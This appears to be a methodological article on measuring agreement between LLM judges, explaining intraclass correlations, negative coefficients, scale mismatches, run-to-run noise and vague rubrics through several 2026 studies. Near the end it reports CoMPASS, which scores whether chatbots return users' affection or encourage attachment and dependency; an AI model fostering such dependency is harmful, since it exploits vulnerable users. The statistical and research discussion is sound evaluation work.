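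A negative alpha is therefore easy to misread. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a value below zero means coders disagree systematically. This fits well enough for that study, which sorted text into categories. With numerical scores, the systematic disagreement may be only that one judge scores every answer two points lower than the other.

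*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports both two-way forms of the coefficient for ratings of mental-health advice. Three experts with psychiatric training and four models rated ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations, nine from models and one from a person, on seven qualities from empathy to safety. The team averaged each source's ratings over the conversations, dropped the judge's own replies and compared each judge with the experts on the remaining nine sources. The results for empathy, rated from 1 to 5, were as follows.

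| Judge | Average above experts | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Consistency hardly varies, while absolute agreement falls steadily as the judges become more generous. GPT-4o's two coefficients and its gap of 0.82 imply a one-way coefficient of about −0.06. The team could have reported good consistency, poor absolute agreement or a negative coefficient from the same ratings.

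These figures describe how well a judge ranks nine sources, not how well it grades a single reply, because averaging over 1,000 conversations removes most of the noise. With only nine sources, the estimates are also imprecise, and the interval for GPT-4o's consistency runs from 0.33 to 0.89. In a sample this small, the term divided by n in the exact formula can even make ICC(A,1) slightly higher than ICC(C,1). For relevance, where Claude's average was only 0.05 points above the experts', the two coefficients were 0.743 and 0.730.

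### One judge spreads its scores more widely

ICC(C,1) ignores a constant gap but not a difference in spread. Let r be Pearson's correlation and q the ratio of the judges' standard deviations. Then

ICC(C,1) = r × 2q / (1 + q²)

If one judge's scores spread twice as widely as the other's, ICC(C,1) cannot exceed 0.8, even when the correlation is perfect. The limit is 0.6 at a ratio of 3 to 1, 0.38 at 5 to 1, and 0.20 at 10 to 1. Adding a constant to one judge's scores does not change the coefficient, but stretching the scale can. Badawi and colleagues describe ICC(C,1) as insensitive to affine shifts and as a test of ordering, but an affine change can stretch a scale as well as move it.

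Differences in spread are common enough to matter. In the Brazilian essay study, Sunkavalli divided the essays into fifths by their human marks. On average, the model judges marked the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower, which put the two groups 278 points closer together. Some of this is regression to the mean, since essays picked for an extreme human mark tend to get a less extreme mark from anyone else. A weaker version of the finding held after a check for that effect. Such compression lowers ICC(C,1), and adding a constant to a judge's marks won't remove it.

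A judge that gives nearly every answer the top mark causes a worse problem. Suppose judge A gives ten answers the marks 1 to 10. Judge B gives the worst answer 8, the next worst 9 and the rest 10. The judges never put two answers in opposite orders, but Spearman's correlation is only 0.70 because of B's ties. ICC(C,1) is 0.29, ICC(A,1) is 0.10 and ICC(1) is −0.31. Stretching B's scale would not help much, since its eight identical marks contain no information about which of those answers is best. If B gave every answer a 10, the covariance and both two-way coefficients would be exactly zero, while Pearson's and Spearman's correlations would be undefined. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) has a milder real case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks for one system clustered near 10 while GPT-5.4's ranged from 6 to 9.

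### Scores on different scales

Some near-zero coefficients come from a mistake in handling the data. Suppose one judge scores from 0 to 10, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The other scores from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and its scores are always exactly ten times the first judge's. The covariance is 40, the variances add up to 404 and d is 45. For a large set of items,

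- ICC(C,1) = 80 / 404 = 0.20
- ICC(A,1) = 80 / 2,429 = 0.03
- ICC(1) = −932.5 / 1,416.5 = −0.66

Dividing the second judge's scores by ten makes all three equal 1. Average errors from different scales also need rescaling before they are compared. Li and colleagues had models grade on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and divided each average error by the width of its scale.

Scales can also run in opposite directions. One judge might rate how safe an answer is from 1 to 5 while the other rates how harmful it is, or one prompt might make 1 the best grade while the other makes it the worst. If the judges agree perfectly about the answers and their scores have the same average and spread, the covariance is negative and all three coefficients are close to −1. Subtracting one judge's scores from 6 fixes the mismatch. Of the scale problems described here, only a reversed scale can make a two-way coefficient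 strongly negative, so an ICC(C,1) far below zero on a large set of items is a reason to check for one.

### Answers that are too much alike

A coefficient can also be low because the answers differ little in quality. If two judges are equally severe, each judge's errors have a variance of 0.5, and the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5, ICC(C,1) is 2.25/2.75, or 0.82. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.33, and if it is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.07. The judges' accuracy and the typical gap between their scores are the same in all three cases.

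Lopsided grades lower the ICC just as they lower alpha. Suppose two judges each pass 95 of 100 answers. If they both fail one answer and each fails four others, they agree on 92 answers, but the ICC is only 0.16. If they fail entirely different answers, they still agree on 90, and the ICC is −0.05. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain percentage agreement next to kappa and alpha because one label is often nearly universal in safety tests. The low coefficient in this example is still a useful warning, because the judges agree mainly by passing almost everything and disagree about nearly every answer that either one fails.

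*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) shows the same pattern in ratings of simulated consultations. The median ICC(2,1) was 0.45 for 14 graded questions and 0.19 for seven yes-or-no safety questions. Raters nearly always answered "yes" to several of the safety questions. Pairs of raters agreed in 83% to 100% of cases on whether the follow-up was appropriate, but the ICC for that question was 0.33.

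*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) includes a simulation that separates a judge's accuracy from the spread of the answers. Classical test theory is the branch of statistics behind most reliability coefficients. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short science answers against lists of ten points, deciding whether each answer contained each point. Zhu had assembled the answers from these points and so knew every correct verdict. The simulation tested KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers. KR-20 is the same calculation as the consistency ICC for an average, with checklist points in place of judges.

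On the 180 answers for which the judge returned a usable set of verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 when calculated from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 when calculated from the correct ones. A judge that never made a mistake would have received the same mediocre score, so 0.52 is not a measure of the judge's reliability. The match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered by question, which raised the coefficient. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.47.

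Zhu then simulated sets of answers with different spreads in quality, keeping the error rate at the judge's actual 4.7%. KR-20 rose from 0.01 for the most uniform set to 0.68 for the most varied. In another comparison, a judge that was wrong 20% of the time had a KR-20 of 0.46 on a varied set, while one that was wrong 10% of the time had 0.45 on a narrower set. Zhu recommends reporting any reliability coefficient with the standard deviation of the correct scores and the coefficient a perfect judge would have got. KR-20 uses a single judge, so Zhu's design lacked the information a second judge adds. But the ICC depends on the spread of the answers in the same way.

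The mental-health ratings probably contain this effect too. GPT-4o's consistency with the experts was 0.85 for guidance but 0.48 for safety. The experts' averages for the nine models ran from 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance but only from 4.46 to 4.96 for safety, so there was much less difference between models for a judge to detect. Badawi and colleagues suggest instead that safety and relevance may require expertise that the models lack. Some of the low values must have another cause, either real disagreement or chance, because o4-mini's consistency was 0.34 for relevance and 0.87 for understanding, even though the experts' averages ran from about 4.1 to 4.9 for both.

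Easy items raise the coefficient, so *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) left two easily separated anchor answer sheets out of its ICC(2,1). The same paper explains a value of 0 as meaning that the score depends on who graded the answer and not on what was written. That explanation fits judges with very different standards, but not judges whose scores almost match on a set of nearly identical answers.

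### Negative by chance

If two judges' scores are unrelated, their sample covariance is as likely to be negative as positive. With 40 items and similar spreads in the two judges' scores, about 95% of consistency coefficients would fall between −0.31 and 0.31. So a small negative value in a small study usually means only that the true value is near zero. Liljequist and colleagues explain a negative ICC(1) the same way, as a bad estimate, but their explanation assumes that the judges are equally severe.

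Dinc and Ardic (2026) report negative coefficients from a study with two judges in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*. Four models answered 40 invented cases about choosing a device to treat a patient's blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then each graded every answer out of 12, so each model could earn up to 480 points from each judge.

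| Answers by | Claude's total | GPT-4o's total | ICC(2,1), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 | −0.123 (−0.331 to 0.132) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 | 0.048 (−0.267 to 0.352) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 | 0.029 (−0.139 to 0.240) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 | −0.149 (−0.436 to 0.166) |

ICC(2,1) is the absolute-agreement form, so a difference in severity cannot account for the two negative values. Dinc and Ardic attribute them to a ceiling effect, because both judges gave the answers by GPT-4o and Claude at least 85% of the available points, which left little variation to detect. That may explain the coefficient for GPT-4o's answers, but not the even lower one for Llama's, since the judges gave Llama's answers only 56% and 63% of the points. All four intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain the signs.

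According to a figure caption, the study did not keep GPT-4o's case-by-case grades for two of the four models, and the values in the figure were reconstructed from totals. Those two models, GPT-4o and Llama, are the ones with negative coefficients. A total determines a judge's average score but not the score for each case. If the coefficients were also calculated from reconstructed grades, they provide little or no evidence about whether the judges agreed on individual cases.

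For all 160 answers together, the ICC(2,1) was 0.153, and the paper gives the ratio MSR/MSE as 1.39. From that ratio, the consistency form of the ICC is (1.39 − 1)/(1.39 + 1), or 0.16. Removing the average difference between the judges would barely have raised the coefficient, so its low value did not come from judges who ranked the answers alike but used the scale differently.

The reliability of an average can also have a wide interval. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded Korean essays, and the reliability of their average was 0.82 for the total mark but 0.23 for natural phrasing. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.23 for three readers corresponds to about 0.09 for one. The intervals for natural phrasing and two kinds of creativity included zero. According to the paper, scores clustered at the top of the scale add to the uncertainty.

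### How low the coefficient can go

ICC(C,1) is lowest when every item has the same average score, which makes MSR zero. With k judges, the coefficient is then −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two judges, −0.5 for three and about −0.11 for ten. The minimum is closer to zero with more judges because two judges can rank answers in exactly opposite orders, but a third cannot be the opposite of both. ICC(1) has the same minimum, and so does ICC(A,1) when there are many items. A coefficient of −0.1 is therefore close to the lowest possible value with ten judges, but far from it with two.

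The average-measures forms have no lower limit. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models with a panel of judges, reports ICC(3,k), which divides by MSR alone and so falls without bound as MSR approaches zero. With two judges, any single-score coefficient below −1/3 gives an average-measures coefficient below −1. In the example with scales of 0–10 and 0–100, the one-way coefficient of −0.66 becomes −3.85 for the average. Such a value usually indicates that the scores need correcting before anyone averages them, and it can't be read as a degree of reliability.

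Other software would report zero for the same data. Subtracting mean squares can give a negative estimate of the variance between items, whereas a multilevel model fits the variances directly and normally does not let them fall below zero. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* explains that the ICC in that framework is non-negative because variances are. Some researchers set negative estimates to zero by hand, as in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention*, which attributes them to sampling error. The R package irr returns negative values unchanged, and *Reliability of DNA methylation measures using Illumina methylation BeadChip* treats these as a sign that the true coefficient is close to zero. TIBCO's manual page *Example 4* describes a program that marks a negative variance estimate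 in orange.

Setting a negative coefficient to zero is reasonable when it is negative by chance. It is misleading when the cause is a large gap in severity between the judges or a reversed scale, because 0.00 suggests that the scores are unrelated, while −0.66 would have prompted someone to check the data.

### Finding the cause

The quickest way to find out why a coefficient is low is to plot one judge's scores against the other's, with a diagonal line where the two scores are equal. Many points will overlap if the judges use whole numbers, so it helps to shift each point by a small random amount.

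| What the plot looks like | Likely cause | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Points along a line parallel to the diagonal | Different severity | ICC(C,1) high, ICC(A,1) lower, ICC(1) lowest and perhaps negative |
| Points along a rising line much flatter or steeper than the diagonal | Different spread, or scores left on different scales | Spearman's correlation high, ICC(C,1) low |
| A band along the top or bottom of one judge's scale | A judge stuck at one end | ICC(C,1) low, Spearman's correlation reduced by ties |
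| Points along a falling line | A reversed scale | Spearman's correlation and ICC(C,1) strongly negative |
| A small cloud on the diagonal | Answers too much alike | All near zero, with small gaps between scores |
| A large cloud with no direction | Noise or real disagreement | All near zero, with large gaps between scores |

The next step is to measure the differences visible in the plot by comparing the judges' averages, their standard deviations, and the share of answers to which each gave the highest or lowest possible score. The third step is to compute Spearman's correlation, which differences in severity and spread don't affect. If it is high, the judges agree about the order and the problem is how they use the scale. A low value is less informative, because ties and a narrow range of answers both reduce it.

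The three single-score ICCs are worth comparing only after that. The comparison shows how much the judges' difference in severity affects the coefficient. If ICC(C,1) is well below Pearson's correlation, the judges' scores have different spreads. If ICC(C,1) is negative, the explanation is a reversed scale, chance or a real difference in which answers the judges prefer, rather than severity. The confidence interval helps to rule out chance.

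The two clouds in the table are the hardest cases. When the cloud is small, adding some answers of clearly different quality will show whether the judges can detect large differences, but the coefficient for the original answers should be kept separate. When the cloud is large, each judge should grade the same answers again. A judge that cannot reproduce its own scores is too noisy to agree with another judge. If both judges reproduce their scores but still rank the answers differently, they are applying different standards. Dinc and Ardic had each judge grade only once, and they acknowledge that this cannot fully separate noise from a difference in standards.

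## When do two judges disagree about quality itself?

Sometimes two judges prefer different answers, and adjusting their scales would not make them agree. The criterion may be vague, or the rubric may leave open how to treat a particular kind of answer. Random variation in a judge's own scores can produce similar disagreement, so researchers need to measure that variation before they attribute the disagreement to the rubric.

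### Two judges, four criteria

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, a 2026 study by Theodore Cochran, reports its judges' agreement on each criterion separately. Cochran compared two systems for answering questions about a collection of 24 research papers. The first uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the papers for relevant passages and writes an answer from them. The second turns the papers into a wiki of linked pages in advance, and a model browses the wiki to answer each question. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers for both systems.

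Each system answered 13 questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria, without being told which system had produced each answer. Cochran registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before grading began.

| Criterion | Spearman's correlation | ICC(2,1) | Gemini's average minus GPT-5.4's | Correlation of within-question differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
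| Groundedness: claims trace back to the sources | 0.035 | 0.041 | +2.27 | 0.323 |
| Conflict awareness: the answer names contradictory findings | 0.406 | 0.247 | +1.50 | 0.302 |
| Structure: one connected account instead of fragments | 0.653 | 0.452 | +1.12 | 0.312 |
| Links between papers: the answer combines two or more papers | 0.809 | 0.812 | +0.19 | 0.705 |

The judges agreed closely about links between papers, which they could more or less count, but hardly at all about groundedness, which required an overall impression of the answer.

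### Testing the scale explanation

The judges' groundedness scores had a rank correlation of 0.035, so they disagreed about ranking. Gemini's scores were also more than two points higher on average, but a constant difference in severity would not affect the rank correlation. In an earlier version of the paper, Cochran had concluded from the judges' averages and largest gaps that they disagreed mainly about level, not ranking. Cochran corrected that conclusion for groundedness after the rank correlation showed it was wrong.

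The last column of the table comes from a further test. For each judge and question, Cochran subtracted the RAG answer's score from the wiki answer's score, then correlated the judges' 13 differences. The subtraction removes a constant shift and any tendency to score both answers to a question high or low. Agreement on groundedness rose only to 0.32.

Conflict awareness and structure did no better on the same test, so that figure does not distinguish groundedness from them. Both judges gave the wiki higher average scores for structure, which raised their correlation across all 26 answers, but they agreed much less about which questions gave the wiki its biggest advantage. On groundedness, they disagreed even about which system scored higher on average. GPT-5.4 gave RAG 7.00 and the wiki 6.31, while Gemini gave RAG 8.15 and the wiki 9.69.

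Some of the disagreement also came from Gemini's scores clustering at the top of the scale. The paper's appendix tables imply that Gemini gave 11 of the 13 wiki answers a 10 for groundedness, while GPT-5.4's scores for the same 11 ranged from 4 to 8. Gemini's scores for the RAG answers were more spread out, from 4 to 10, but the tables still imply a correlation of only about 0.27 between the two judges. GPT-5.4 gave one RAG answer a 4 where Gemini gave it a 10, and gave another a 9 where Gemini gave it a 4. The judges ranked these two answers in opposite order, so stretching or shifting Gemini's scale could not fix both disagreements.

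This disagreement affected one of the registered hypotheses, that RAG would be at least as well grounded as the wiki on three single-fact questions. RAG led by 2.00 points in GPT-5.4's scores and trailed by 0.67 in Gemini's. The average of the two put RAG ahead by 0.67, so the hypothesis passed, but it would have failed with Gemini as the only judge. Gemini scored RAG above the wiki on two of the three questions, and RAG trailed overall only because of the other one, where GPT-5.4 gave it a 9 and Gemini gave it a 4.

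All these figures are rough because there are so few answers. Even if the 26 answers are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the groundedness correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.42, which rules out close agreement but not a modest amount. Four criteria are also too few to show that concrete wording causes agreement, and Cochran did not vary the wording. The systems also differed most on links between papers, where both judges gave the wiki an average of about 9.5 or 10 and RAG little more than 5. Large differences between items make it easier for judges to agree. Cochran suggests rewriting one criterion at several levels of detail to test whether the wording is responsible.

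### Vague criteria

A vague criterion leaves the judge to decide what to count. One judge might score groundedness by the share of claims that the sources support, while another might mark an answer down heavily for a single invented figure. Both approaches are reasonable, but they will rank a long answer with one bad error and a short, thinly sourced answer quite differently.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) provides some of the experimental evidence that Cochran's study lacks. Clarifying the wording of rubrics increased agreement between model judges, but not their agreement with people. Yagubyan gave two judges a second prompt with the same meaning as the first, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. The answers were close in quality, so even a small change in the prompt could change the verdict.

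*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a similar gradient from concrete to abstract traits in a much larger set of answers. The 25 models each answered 20 everyday prompts five times, giving 2,500 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on five traits, but no judge rated models from its own company. The judges' figures below cover the 1,499 replies that all three rated. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the replies.

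| Trait | Typical behaviour | Judges' average Pearson correlation | Judges' ICC(2,1) | People's ICC(2,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Refuses or treats unclear requests with caution | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help | 0.659 | 0.612 | 0.42 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.527 | 0.488 | 0.18 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.481 | 0.425 | 0.25 |
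| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgment | 0.324 | 0.308 | 0.20 |

The human figures are for averaged ratings and the model figures are for single judges, so it makes sense to compare only the order of the traits. Guardedness and verbosity ranked highest for both groups. A refusal or disclaimer is visible in the text, but whether a reply is deferential depends on what the reader thinks the assistant should have volunteered. Contreras suggests the judges may apply different conversational norms.

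The ICC for each trait is only slightly below the Pearson correlation, so differences in severity and spread explain little of the disagreement about deference. However, the replies may have varied less in deference than in guardedness, which would lower both coefficients for deference.

Judges can also agree on a concrete trait because they rely on the same easy cue, and still be wrong. The judges' verbosity ratings for the 25 models correlated at 0.87 with the length of the replies, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges come closest to human raters when a rubric describes something visible in the text. When the meaning of a grade depends on outside knowledge, such as how an essay compares with those of other language learners, the judges tend to err in the same direction. A vague rubric may then produce a shared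 error instead of a disagreement.

Breaking a rubric into many small questions doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked reports from three research assistants against 931 criteria. They gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest assistant but only 0.40 for the strongest. The judges agreed more about obvious failures than about good reports, which are the ones a close comparison depends on.

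Cochran had the same problem after replacing the broad question about groundedness with one about individual claims. GPT-5.4 and two people checked whether the cited passages supported each of 100 claims. When the choice was between supported and not supported, the two people agreed with each other on 94 claims. GPT-5.4 agreed with one of them on 69 and the other on 65, even after Cochran fixed an error that had cut off part of the evidence. In every remaining disagreement, the person called the claim supported and GPT-5.4 called it partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted. All three had the same instruction to be strict about partial support, but GPT-5.4 applied it more strictly than the people did.

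### When the rubric has no rule

A rubric can work well for most answers and fail on one kind. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 exam essays. With each essay, every grader had the question, the official grading regulation and a reference answer.

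The regulation uses a single score for both the correctness of the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. Three of the essays, all on a question of company law, reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decides the case. The regulation has no rule for this omission, so the graders had to choose a category themselves.

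| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Across all 15 essays, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models in the table. Without these three essays, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The examiners agreed well on the rest, so Examiner A was not simply severe. The models' written reasons mentioned the missing provision for all nine grades, and the models differed from Examiner A only on how much the omission should lower the grade.

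Of all 26 models, 22 gave these essays an average of 5 or more, in or near the range of examiners B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, with an average of 2.33, though it gave one of the three essays a 5.5. The other three models fell in between. A team that chose two of the 26 at random would have about a 71% chance of picking two of those 22. It could then see good agreement and never learn that qualified examiners dispute the grades. The evidence is thin, since it rests on three essays, one legal point and a single dissenting examiner, but it suggests that high agreement between models can hide a gap in the rubric.

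Two other models in the study had low correlations with the examiners, for different reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for correct conclusions even when its own comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, and its scores correlated at −0.21 with Examiner B's. It gave the two parts of the regulation different weights, and any rubric that combines several qualities into one score can lead to this. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5. This is a problem with how it used the scale, although it also blurred the distinctions between essays.

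### How noise limits agreement

Noise within each judge sets a ceiling on how closely two judges can agree, and the ceiling can be calculated. Suppose judge A grades the same answers many times. Let R_A be the share of the variance in its single-run scores that comes from stable differences between answers and not from changes between runs, and let R_B be the same for judge B. Random variation increases the variance of each judge's scores, but it adds nothing to their covariance if the two judges' random errors are independent. It follows that

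r = r* × √(R_A × R_B),

where r is the correlation between single runs of the two judges and r* is the correlation between the averages they would reach over many runs. Statisticians call the reduction attenuation, and the formula goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. Since r* can't be more than 1, the square root is the highest correlation that single runs can be expected to show.

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score each answer 50 times. The ICC between runs was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Even if the two judges' averages over many runs correlated perfectly, their single-run scores would correlate at only about √(0.575 × 0.774) = 0.67. If the observed single-run correlation were 0.50, the estimated correlation between the long-run averages would be 0.50/0.67, or about 0.75.

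Nearly all of Yagubyan's answers were good, averaging above 9 out of 10, so the same judges would have a higher ceiling on a more varied set.

Yagubyan also had each judge choose between the two answers in each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own most common one. This rate averaged 2.9% for about half of the 29 pairs and 23.6% for the others. At temperature zero, it fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so some of the changes probably reflect a preference for a position rather than chance.

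Noise does not explain most of the disagreement between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan compared each judge's most common verdict over 50 runs, which should remove nearly all the random variation except on the closest pairs. The judges still agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, with a kappa of 0.51. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, which may reflect different thresholds for a tie more than different criteria for quality.

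### How noisy are judges?

Estimates of run-to-run reliability vary widely. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In another, they chose between two MT-Bench conversations. Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same judge was as follows.

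| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into a Qwen model | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

If we treat alpha as a reliability, the ceiling for Llama and DeepSeek on the summaries is only about 0.45. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of conversations.

Taking the majority of three runs made all three judges more accurate against the human labels for the summaries. Llama's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries, rose from an average of 59.1% for a single run to 61.4%. DeepSeek's rose from 69.8% to 72.3% and Qwen3's from 79.4% to 80.6%. With random sampling turned off, the three judges scored 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2% respectively. Each of these figures is within about one standard deviation of the single-run average, so it is safer to conclude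 that turning off sampling makes a judge repeatable but not more accurate than to conclude, as Haldar and Hockenmaier do, that it hurts performance.

Other studies have found far steadier judges. Of the 17 judges Norman and colleagues measured, the twelve steadiest on MT-Bench had alphas between runs of 0.93 to 0.99 there and 0.84 to 0.98 on the harder JudgeBench. With reliabilities like these, noise would hardly limit agreement. One of the twelve, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.95 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 for Haldar and Hockenmaier's least reliable judge, an older and closely related model. Such a large gap probably has as much to do with prompts and settings as with the models. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), twelve models, each with three prompts, graded the same data five times at temperature zero, and agreement between runs never fell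 below 95.5%.

Teams therefore have to measure reliability for their own judge, prompt and answers. Even a small check is useful. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 proposed solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The ICC(2,1), which estimates the reliability of a single run, was 0.748, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.87. The estimate for the average of the five runs was 0.937.

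Averages over many answers are steadier, but not always steady enough to separate models with similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded the same 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These widths were small compared with the full range between models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

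Repeated runs can also show that a disagreement is more than noise. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same answers three times at temperature zero. The ICC between runs was 0.977, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three. Yet the rank correlation between Haiku and a second judge was only 0.60. Noise alone would explain this only if the second judge's reliability were about 0.37, since √(0.977 × 0.37) ≈ 0.60. Unless the second judge was that inconsistent, the two were applying different standards.

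The same reasoning applies roughly to groundedness in Cochran's study. If GPT-5.4 and Gemini each had a reliability of 0.75, close to Gemini's figure for the space-mission solutions, correcting for noise would raise their correlation only from 0.035 to 0.05, and the upper end of the interval from 0.42 to 0.56. Gemini's reliability on this criterion could be lower than 0.75 because it gave many identical 10s. Measuring how much lower would require grading the same 26 answers repeatedly.

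## Can judges agree on a ranking and still reverse a study's conclusions?

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to score 800 conversations and test whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, and both judges put the eight chatbots in almost the same order. But their scores led to different conclusions on 10 of the study's 24 main tests, and in 7 of those the effect was positive with one judge's scores and negative with the other's.

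### How CoMPASS works

Claude Sonnet 4 played the user, in one of four roles such as a computer science student or a recently widowed retiree. In the control conversations, the user kept to ordinary topics. In the others, the user gradually began to treat the chatbot as a person (anthropomorphism), express affection for it (attachment), hand over decisions to it (dependency), or do all three. Each of the eight models had five conversations of up to 12 exchanges for every combination of role and condition.

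Claude Sonnet 4 also served as the main judge, and GPT-5.2 graded the same conversations independently. Both scored every reply on seven signals, such as whether the chatbot returned the user's affection. A 0 meant the reply maintained a boundary, 1 that it was neutral, 2 that it mildly reinforced the attachment, and 3 that it actively did so. The team averaged the signals into a score for each kind of pressure and an overall score.

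The team had decided in advance that the rank correlation between the judges should be at least 0.6. Across all 800 conversations, it was 0.62 for anthropomorphism, 0.73 for attachment, 0.75 for dependency and 0.80 for the overall score, so every score passed.

### Agreement within one model

The correlations look much worse when calculated separately for each model's 100 conversations.

| Model tested | Average score from Claude Sonnet 4 | Standard deviation of those scores | Spearman's correlation between judges | Average gap between judges |
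|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Grok 3 Fast | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| All 800 conversations | | | 0.80 | 0.68 |

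Within a single model, the correlation between the two judges' scores averages 0.47. The pooled figure is higher because both judges gave the Grok and Gemini models much higher scores than the Claude models, and pooling groups with different averages raises a correlation just as it raises an ICC. Differences between the eight models accounted for nearly half of the variance in the scores Claude Sonnet 4 gave to whole conversations.

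Pooling can create a correlation where none exists within the groups. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) constructs an example with two classes of product change. Within each class, a change's effect on an offline evaluation has no correlation with its effect on users. Pooling the classes produces a squared correlation of 0.81 because one class is higher on both measures.

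Each of CoMPASS's main tests compares a model's conversations under pressure with the same model's control conversations, so the relevant correlations are those within models. Four of the eight models would have fallen far below the 0.6 minimum. Singh and colleagues attribute the low values to the narrow range of those models' scores, and the table supports this. The judges' scores were closest together for the two Claude models, yet their rank correlations for those models were below 0.3. But the tests look for effects within that same narrow range, so the low correlations still suggest that the results may depend on the judge.

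### What changed with the judge

The two judges used the bottom of the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of turns, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to 8.9% and a 1 to 61.4%. Singh and colleagues ran their whole analysis separately with each judge's scores.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score in control conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Significant effects of one kind of pressure, out of 24 | 22 | 12 |
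| Effects below zero, out of the same 24 | 1 | 8 |
| Significant effects of combined pressure, out of 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Highest model average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |

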